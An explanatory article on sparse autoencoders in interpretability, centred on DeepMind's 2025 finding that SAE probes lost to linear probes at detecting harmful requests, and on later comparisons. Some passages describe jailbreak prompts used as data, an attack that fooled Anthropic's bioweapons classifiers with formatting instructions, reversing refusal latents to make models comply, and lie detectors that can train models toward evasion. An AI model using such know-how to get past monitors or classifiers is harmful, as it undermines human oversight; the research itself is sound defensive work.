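# How interpretability researchers responded to Google DeepMind's 2025 negative results on sparse autoencoders

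## What sparse autoencoders are and what DeepMind reported

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to make that activity readable. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret directly. An SAE rewrites each list as a combination of a few units out of many thousands, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one idea a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. By the start of 2025, SAEs and closely related methods were the field's most popular way to break activations into parts without labelled data.

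On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published an informal research update on the forum LessWrong, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The team reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and that it was moving its effort to other work. (LessWrong lists Neel Nanda first, but the text itself names Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues first.) Much of the later argument depends on details of the method and of this experiment.

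### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes vectors of numbers, called activation vectors, for every token. The main one is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries. The obvious way to look for meaning is to pick one coordinate of an activation vector, called a neuron, and collect the texts that make its value large.

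This often fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation comes from Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In this account, a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most texts, two overlapping directions will seldom be in use at once, so the model can store more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference. This arrangement is called superposition. Each neuron would then pick up a small share of many concept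 directions and so look polysemantic. This fits the observation that neurons in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic, but it remains a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of DeepMind, left open whether superposition is true or merely a useful way to think.

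### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the concept directions are there to be found, and an SAE is a method for finding them from activations alone. It has two layers. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

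and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the result:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ are the SAE's latents. There are many more of them than there are entries in $\mathbf{x}$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by its direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

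$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents become active, or as they become more strongly active. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Raising it leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy of $\mathbf{x}$ less accurate. The loss does not measure whether the latents are meaningful. Researchers hope that a network trained to describe each activation with very few latents will learn ones that match the concepts the model itself uses.

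SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) penalised the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm). TopK SAEs keep the K largest latents and zero the rest. DeepMind's JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes any value below it, and penalises the number of latents that remain. An SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per token, so a low L0 means high sparsity.

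A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a model component's output from that component's input rather than reconstructing its own input, so that its latents describe a step of computation. Crosscoders extend the idea to several layers at once.

After training, researchers still have to find out what each latent responds to, a step that Cunningham and colleagues automated. They gave GPT-4 samples of text on which a latent was active, had it write a description, and then had a language model use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, their latents scored well above neurons and above the directions that older statistical methods found, though the advantage shrank in the model's later layers. Scores varied widely between latents. Among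 the first five in one layer, a latent for the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as actions by a subject or object scored −0.11. Another latent was active only on apostrophes, but other latents covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". A latent could therefore be easy to name and still respond to only part of the concept in its name.

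### What researchers hoped for by 2024

Early work used small models, but in May 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed that the method could also be applied to a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy or insecure code.

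The latents also affected the model's behaviour. Researchers can change what a model writes by altering its activations while it runs, for example by raising the value of one latent. This is called steering, and Templeton and colleagues found that its effects matched their interpretations of the latents. They warned that a latent for lying does not show that a model lies, and they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's computation faithfully. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

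DeepMind's team also put a lot of work into SAEs. In an earlier progress update, it had named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The largest product of this work was Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of openly available language models. Its main release contained more than 400 SAEs with a total of over 30 million latents, and Lieberum and colleagues reported that producing them took more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. They hoped that such tools could one day help to detect and fix hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. They also noted that the field had no agreed way to measure how good an SAE is.

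In a later exchange on X, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic copied into the comments under the March 2025 post, Nanda distinguished three expectations of SAEs that had been conflated in this period. The first was that SAEs would find "unknown unknowns", concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The second was that they would represent concepts crisply, each with its own latent. The third was that they would ideally give a complete decomposition, with nothing important left out. Nanda thought the first was still promising and said the DeepMind experiment had tested the other two.

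### The test: probes for harmful intent

No one has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's latents against. Smith and colleagues therefore compared SAEs with a strong baseline on a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible. The task had to be measurable and matter to other people, and the team wanted one where it thought SAEs might have an edge. It chose detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised in ways absent from the classifier's training data.

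The baseline was a dense linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects a model's activations on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, then fits weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ is high for activation vectors $\mathbf{x}$ from the first group and low for those from the second. The probe is dense because it can use every coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$. A k-sparse SAE probe is also a linear classifier, but it can use only k SAE latents as inputs. With k = 1, it applies a threshold to a single latent.

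The team expected dense probes to win on data like the training data, because dense probes are trained with labels and SAEs are not. The more interesting test was out-of-distribution (OOD), on data of a different kind. A probe does worse there if it has learned spurious correlations, which are patterns that match the label in the training set but not elsewhere. A dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit such patterns. The team thought a probe limited to a handful of meaningful latents should have to rely on the concept itself.

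The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. To make both classes harder to classify, the team combined harmful prompts with jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model past its refusals. It also put alarming text inside innocent requests, such as one asking only for the text's word count.

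For the OOD set, the team used different prompt sources, jailbreaks and innocent wrappers. The prompts came from AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. Two jailbreaks, "evil confidant" and "Pliny", appeared only in this set, while the training data had four others. The new wrappers were instructions to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. The team put the weaker versions in training when jailbreaks varied in strength, so that the probes had to generalise to stronger ones. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test.

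The team applied the probes to layer 20 activations, where they were most reliable, in Gemma 2 9B IT, the version of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 tuned to follow instructions. Taking the highest value across all the tokens in a prompt worked best, and using only the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well.

### What the probes scored

DeepMind measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0. The dense probe was almost perfect on every test set, including jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

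| | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the model's activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when the probe reads Gemma Scope reconstructions instead | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when it reads reconstructions from SAEs finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Smith and colleagues also tried probes on k latents, with k from 2 to 50. Those with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they fell behind on the OOD set. This was the opposite of the prediction that sparsity would help there.

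The k-sparse probes did worse than the dense probe on the OOD set, but how much worse is less clear. The team presented the sparse-probe results as plots, and its descriptions of them differ in tone. In the summary at the top of the post, the team calls the k-sparse probes "distinctly worse". In the detailed results, it says that using five or more latents largely closes the gap to the dense probe, though a small gap generally remains, and that the best single latent from a finetuned SAE comes close in some cases. These results cover one model, one layer and one concept.

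The baseline scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a visible margin. The team had allowed for this and would have taken a close result from a clearly different kind of classifier as a good sign. Nanda wrote in the exchange on X that he would have been content with slightly worse performance from the SAEs. He took the gap as a sign that they had not found the right concepts.

The team also considered whether the SAEs' training data had hurt their performance. The Gemma Scope SAEs for this model had been trained on the chat model's activations on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. They might therefore lack latents for chat-specific concepts such as harmful requests. So the team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data, and separately finetuned the existing ones on it. Both helped by about the same amount, and finetuning closed roughly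 half the gap to the dense probe. Further variations, including resetting some of the latents before finetuning and adding the probe's training prompts to the data, made no significant difference, though the team acknowledged that its set-up might be too noisy to show small effects.

For the lower rows of the table, the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$, which removes the limit on the number of latents and tests only what the SAE has preserved. The probe's score barely changed on familiar data, but on the OOD set it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the finetuned SAEs. If those figures are in AUROC, like the team's other probe scores, the probe went from misordering at most one pair of prompts in a thousand to misordering about one in twenty. The team concluded that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. Finetuning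 recovered only about a fifth of the loss, so training on chat data did more to concentrate the concept in a few latents than to restore what the reconstruction had dropped.

### The question-mark latent

SAEs did succeed at one thing during the project, which was revealing a flaw in the data. In an early run, the team looked at which latents best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and one of the best responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. There were other accidental differences in format, such as prompts that ended in brackets, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation.

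The team normalised the formatting before running the comparison, so the dense probe trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean. Without the cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the accidental cues and generalised less well. The team acknowledged that their numbers therefore understate what the SAEs contributed.

How much the SAEs contributed depends on whether anyone would have found the flaw without them. Smith and colleagues wrote that they might never have noticed it using linear probes alone, short of reading through the data by hand, but also that they could plausibly have found it by other means given more time. They based the second view on a parallel study that had exposed similar flaws by looking at the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

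### Why the SAE probes may have failed

The authors offered four explanations:

- "Harmful intent", as these datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then give a sparse probe nothing suitable to select.
- The concept may be simple, but the SAEs may have learned its ingredients badly, so that no small set of latents captures it cleanly.
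- The SAEs' dictionaries are incomplete. If a relevant direction is missing, the probe has to approximate it with whatever latents there are.
- An SAE may have latents for the spurious patterns that are just as good as its latents for the real ones. A sparse probe would then have no reason to prefer the real ones.

They guessed that several of these explanations applied at once, and the explanations point to different remedies. Badly learned or missing latents would be a reason to train better SAEs. If a well-functioning SAE does not isolate a concept that people care about, the method itself is the problem. A milder explanation is that harmful intent may be a fuzzy category that depends on the labellers' values, though the team found it odd that a linear probe would then generalise so well. Researchers could manually remove latents that track spurious patterns. The team thought it had in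 effect already done this when it cleaned the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

The experiment could not show which of these explanations was right, and the authors said they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on OOD data. They concluded that, whatever the cause, their SAEs did not supply the concept needed for an important task, while a linear probe found a usable direction for it. They added that probes might already serve as low-compute monitors for unsafe behaviour in the most capable models.

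### What the team decided

The team's stated decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. It was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs, but it would keep SAEs in its toolkit. The team did not call SAEs useless or advise others to stop working on them, though it thought they were unlikely to transform interpretability. It also thought that transcoders and crosscoders would not be game-changers soon, and plausibly never would be. It speculated that the field as a whole had put somewhat too much effort into SAEs.

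The decision rested on more than the harmful-intent experiment. Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and cited parallel studies in which SAEs had performed poorly on other tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, though it was not independent of DeepMind, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote it. Farrell and colleagues had tested SAEs for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and Wu and colleagues had tested them for steering. The successes the DeepMind team knew of that had a fair baseline were mostly in narrow or contrived cases, such as detecting whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). The team saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and suggest hypotheses about datasets.

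The team's case also rested on faults in SAEs themselves. Weak activations of a latent often have no clear meaning. A latent may also fail to activate on many texts that contain its concept. In feature absorption, a latent for words beginning with "e" can miss "elephant" because a more specific latent activates instead. For further problems, the team pointed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which reports that replacing activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE made the model predict text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Nanda gave the same reasons on X: several failed tasks, the accumulating faults and few convincing successes. He added that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing experiment.

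The team advised people who continued working on SAEs to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more on finding the cause of a known fault and checking that a change removes it. The same post included an example. The usual sparsity penalty limits how many latents are active on average, but it allows a few to be active almost all the time. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's activation frequency. This largely removed latents active on more than about a tenth of tokens and made reconstruction slightly worse, but the team had not tried the new SAEs on probing or steering. When a commenter questioned the idea, one of the authors replied that they would probably have checked it further if they were continuing with SAE work.

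The team named three directions to explore instead: comparing the internals of related models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. It said it might return to SAEs if it saw an important and tractable line of research, or if others made real progress on the core faults. Google still released more SAEs later in 2025, when it published Gemma Scope 2. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

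## Tests of whether SAE probes lose to simple probes elsewhere

No one outside DeepMind is known to have rerun its harmful-intent experiment. Outsiders could not copy it exactly, because part of the OOD set came from internal chat data, but they could come close. Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope are openly available, and other researchers regularly use HarmBench, Alpaca and AdvBench. Researchers have, however, compared SAE probes with simpler probes on other models, datasets and concepts, in some cases before the March 2025 post. Most of these comparisons support DeepMind's finding that a good simple probe is hard to beat. SAE probes did better in a few, but those results depend heavily on the choice of simple probe.

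### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose two lead authors were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the broadest comparison. They released it in February 2025, a month before DeepMind's post, and presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Nanda led the project as senior author, and Rajamanoharan, also of DeepMind, was another of the five authors, so the comparison is parallel evidence and not an independent replication.

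The authors collected 113 datasets, each based on a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are simple, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The authors ran every text through Gemma 2 9B and saved the activation vector of the last token at layer 20.

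To build an SAE probe, they passed these vectors through a Gemma Scope SAE and compared each latent's average value on the "yes" texts with its average on the "no" texts. They kept the k latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to those. They used k = 16 for probes that were easy to inspect and k = 128 for better performance. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. For each size they used the least sparse SAE (the one with the highest L0), because less sparse SAEs had made better probes in preliminary tests. The number of latents had hardly mattered in those tests.

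The five baselines used the full activation vector. Logistic regression, which is essentially the dense linear probe from the DeepMind experiment, was most often the best. The others were logistic regression on the vector's main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network.

With this many probes and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. The authors' safeguard was a design they called the "quiver of arrows", which copies the position of someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each dataset it works as follows:

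1. Train all the baselines, pick the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on the test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the set, pick again by validation AUROC, and record the test AUROC of the new choice.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of SAE probes, and $p^*(\cdot)$ the method in a set that does best on validation data, the value of having SAE probes is

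$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big)$$

This number can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.91, so the SAE probe is picked. If the baseline scores 0.89 on test data and the SAE probe scores 0.87, having the SAE probe available lowers the test score by 0.02.

The safeguard changed the authors' conclusions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, says that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, when the authors were taking the best test score for each kind of probe. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance which method would be better, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

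They expected SAE probes to lose when training data was plentiful, since an SAE discards some information. Their hope was that a small set of meaningful latents would help when a dense probe had too little or too poor data to learn from. They tested five conditions:

| Condition | What the authors varied | How they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | Validation data favoured an SAE probe on 14 of 113 datasets; average test score fell slightly |
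| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples from 5% to 95% of the data | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| OOD data | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

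In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data and couldn't be used to choose a method, so the methods had to be compared directly.

The quiver design may be slightly unfair to SAEs. The authors acknowledged that adding several SAE probes at once makes it easier to pick one that does well on validation data but worse on test data. They also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse on average. A smaller concern is that they used layer 20 throughout because the baselines did best there. If some concept is easier to isolate with a few latents at another layer, the study would miss it.

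The authors repeated everything except the OOD and interpretability tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using a different family of SAEs. SAE probes again gave no improvement on average, though they did clearly better on a few datasets. The authors also compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

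The OOD condition is the closest to DeepMind's experiment. The authors translated some test texts into other languages, changed the spelling of names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two language tasks. To find out why the SAE probes did poorly, they took three of the worst cases and had one language model describe the eight most important latents in each. Another model ranked the latents by relevance, and the authors removed the least relevant. This raised the OOD score by 0.024 in one case and 0.052 in another, but did not help in the third. These gains were small next to the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so latents for spurious patterns could not be the main cause of the poor OOD scores.

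The "living room" dataset showed a more serious problem. One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, separated the English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French sentences. The authors translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. It tracked an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. DeepMind's team later listed badly learned latents of this kind among its possible explanations.

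### Anthropic's classifiers and the choice of baseline

Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They presented the work as preliminary, like a talk at a lab meeting. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts, using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs whose training data contained extra biology text.

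Their SAE probes did well when they used the whole prompt. The authors took each latent's highest value on any token, a step called max-pooling, and trained the classifier on those maxima. These probes matched or slightly beat probes on the raw activations on synthetic test prompts, but did slightly worse on a test set labelled "human". They had a clear advantage only on OOD data, which consisted of prompts that the authors had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. On those prompts, the SAE probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. DeepMind later found that SAE probes did worse than simple probes on OOD data.

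Kantamneni and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why they had not seen the same advantage. Anthropic had tested only one topic, which might happen to suit SAEs, and its baseline might have been too weak. Anthropic had max-pooled both the latents and the raw activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt. This makes sense for latents, because a high value anywhere suggests that some concept is present. A single coordinate of the raw vector usually has no such meaning, so max-pooling just combines numbers from different tokens. In the 113-dataset study, probes trained on raw activations pooled this way performed poorly.

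The authors therefore built a better simple probe that could also use the whole text. It learns two vectors, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. For a token with activation $\mathbf{x}_t$, the product $\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is that token's vote on the answer, and $\mathbf{q}$ decides how much the vote counts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q})}{\sum_s \exp(\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q})}$$

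The weights $a_t$ add up to 1, so the probe can put most of the weight on the few tokens that matter. It is called an attention probe because attention in language models combines information from different tokens in a similar way.

When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used max-pooled latents against the same last-token baseline, but this comparison favored the SAE probes because only they could read the whole text. Adding the attention probe to the baselines and choosing between methods by validation score reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

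More than half of the apparent gain from pooling came from the extra tokens, not the SAE. The remaining 8.7% is still higher than 2.2%, so pooling may have helped SAE probes a little more than it helped the baselines, but the numbers are small. The paper reports testing 60 random datasets, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 2.2%. The three percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

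Max-pooling had made little difference in DeepMind's own experiment. Smith and colleagues suspected that the model gathers information about harmful content at the end of the user's turn, so earlier tokens add little. They expected attention probes to do well on their task too, but did not test them.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE probes beat simpler ones on safety-related data, but the same question about baselines applies. Their SAE probes pooled latents over all tokens, while their baselines used a single token. The SAE probes also used every latent in the SAE and converted each latent's value to 1 or 0 depending on whether it passed a threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the threshold step in their own pooled test and found that it made the SAE probes worse.

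It also affects the most favourable result from another large laboratory. In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's post, two OpenAI researchers, Tillman and Mossing (2025), published *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, which compared ways of monitoring the company's GPT-4o. They used an SAE with about 512,000 latents that they had finetuned on chat conversations. Their data included 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to factual questions, and film reviews.

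Overall, their max-pooled SAE probes did better than dense probes on the last token, except on the film reviews, where SAE probes did worse when there were few training examples. They attributed this to the pooling, reasoning that the last token of a review already carries most of the information about its tone and the other tokens mainly add noise. Max-pooling the raw activations lowered performance, as Kantamneni and colleagues had also found. They did not try an attention probe, so it is unclear how much of the SAE probes' advantage would remain against one.

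Their out-of-distribution results were closer to DeepMind's. They trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also tested a similar switch between conversations and other passages. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the SAE probes did worse than the dense ones on unfamiliar data in two of the four cases.

Tillman and Mossing got better results by adding a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and training a dense probe on the activations that followed. This "prompted probing" needed fewer labelled examples than the SAE probes and generalised at least as well as the ordinary dense probe in all four cases. Because it requires the model to process extra text, they recommended it where the extra processing is acceptable and SAE probes elsewhere.

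### Finding faults in the data

SAE probes seemed more useful for showing what a classifier had learned. DeepMind's question-mark latent was one example, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found others. One of their datasets contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. A single latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. They looked at the last token of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style.

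They then checked whether a simple probe would also have revealed the fault. They ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and the highest-scoring tokens were again mostly punctuation. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Nanda suggested the check, and they were surprised that it worked.

SAEs did better on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical text, but its activations often conflicted with the dataset's labels. Many of the disputed sentences were plainly ungrammatical but labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers used three language models to classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label 25% of the time. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.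 But where the labels and the majority differed, the latent matched the majority much more often than logistic regression did, probably because the logistic regression was trained on the faulty labels and the SAE was trained without labels.

SAEs might also make a second or third spurious pattern easier to find. Reading the top-scoring tokens of a dense probe shows its strongest pattern, whereas an SAE probe is already divided into latents that a researcher can inspect one at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues offered this as a theoretical advantage and did not test it.

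Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers provide some evidence for it. One important latent predicted that a prompt was harmless when it contained instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or a request for italics. Bricken and colleagues wrote three such instructions and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated almost all 900 altered prompts as harmless. They also made a similar attack from the raw activations, which produced phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", but it mostly failed.

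The comparison was weaker than it could have been because the authors got those phrases from individual coordinates of the activation vector, which often have no clear meaning. They did not run the whole raw-activation classifier over a large body of text, the method that later worked for Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Jailbreaks, lies and deception

In May 2025, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues published *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, on a subject close to DeepMind's, with results that favour SAEs. They searched the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for latents that cause the models to refuse requests. They reported that probes using these latents generalised better than dense probes to adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests.

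This goes against DeepMind's OOD result on a similar task, but the two studies used different models, prompts and ways of choosing latents. DeepMind picked the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts. Yeo and colleagues looked for latents that affect what the model does. They started with the latents whose directions were closest to a direction linked to refusal, then kept those that most influenced whether the model began its answer by refusing. Reversing these latents made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Latents chosen this way may be less likely to track accidental patterns in the training prompts, but DeepMind did not try this method, so it is unclear whether it would have closed the gap in its test.

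Tests on lying and deception have mostly gone against SAEs. The earliest is by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Its paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, February 2025), developed linear probes for deception. Like the 113-dataset study, it came too early to be a response to DeepMind. Smith and colleagues cited it in the March 2025 post as consistent with their own work. They wrote in one sentence that linear probes did better than SAE probes, but gave no figures.

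*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) gives a clearer measure of the gap. It mainly studies what happens when developers use lie detectors in training, but its appendix compares two kinds of detector on the same data. With 3,250 labelled examples, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.993 on raw activations and 0.903 on SAE latents. This means that, given a lie and a truthful answer, the raw-activation detector would rank them in the wrong order less than 1% of the time, and the SAE detector almost 10% of the time. The latents had been chosen in advance for their relevance to deception, which the authors thought might help when labels were scarce. But when they repeated the test with 300 examples, the raw activations were still much better.

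More recent work found a smaller difference. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on full activations in Gemma 2 27B, using several categories of lie from the DolusChat dataset. Both sets of probes used the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. SAE latents did not clearly improve on full activations, although they helped some probes in a "harm-pressure" setting, where signs of deception overlap with other safety-related signals. The authors concluded that the SAE had preserved the information about deception without making it easier to separate. They tested SAEs at only one layer to save compute.

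Developers who want to catch rare misbehaviour may have only a few examples of it, and SAEs should help most in that situation. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this case in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*; Heimersheim had also worked on the Apollo paper. They trained many kinds of probe on as few as one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. The probes had to recognise spam with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B. SAE probes with 1,024 latents were included, but the main findings are averages over the best probes of all kinds, so they do not settle whether SAEs helped.

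On the spam task, probes trained on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than probes trained on one with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408. A higher L0 also went with better probes in the 113-dataset study. If the pattern is general, it is awkward for SAE probing, because a higher L0 means less sparsity, and sparsity is supposed to make the latents readable.

### Personal data at Rakuten

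The strongest result in favour of SAE probes comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in it because it sells interpretability methods to other businesses. In 2025 Goodfire worked with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to detect personal information in messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agents. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the experiments, and Goodfire also presents the project as a customer story.

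The task was to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The researchers could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained on synthetic ones and tested on real messages in English and Japanese. The probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside Rakuten's main model. The SAE had 32,768 latents, eight times the number of entries in the activation vector.

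Goodfire used stronger baselines than most earlier studies that favoured SAEs. It tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on each kind of input and kept the best, which was a random forest for the SAE latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. It also tested attention probes, which it tuned extensively, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model it finetuned for the task.

The measure was recall, the share of personal details that a method finds. The SAE probes did better than all the other probes on real messages, with the widest gap over the probes on raw activations. DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probes when a method had to mark exactly the right tokens, and better when marking half of them was enough. Goodfire acknowledged that finetuning a small model is the better choice in some settings, but argued for probes because a company already running one can add others at almost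 no extra cost.

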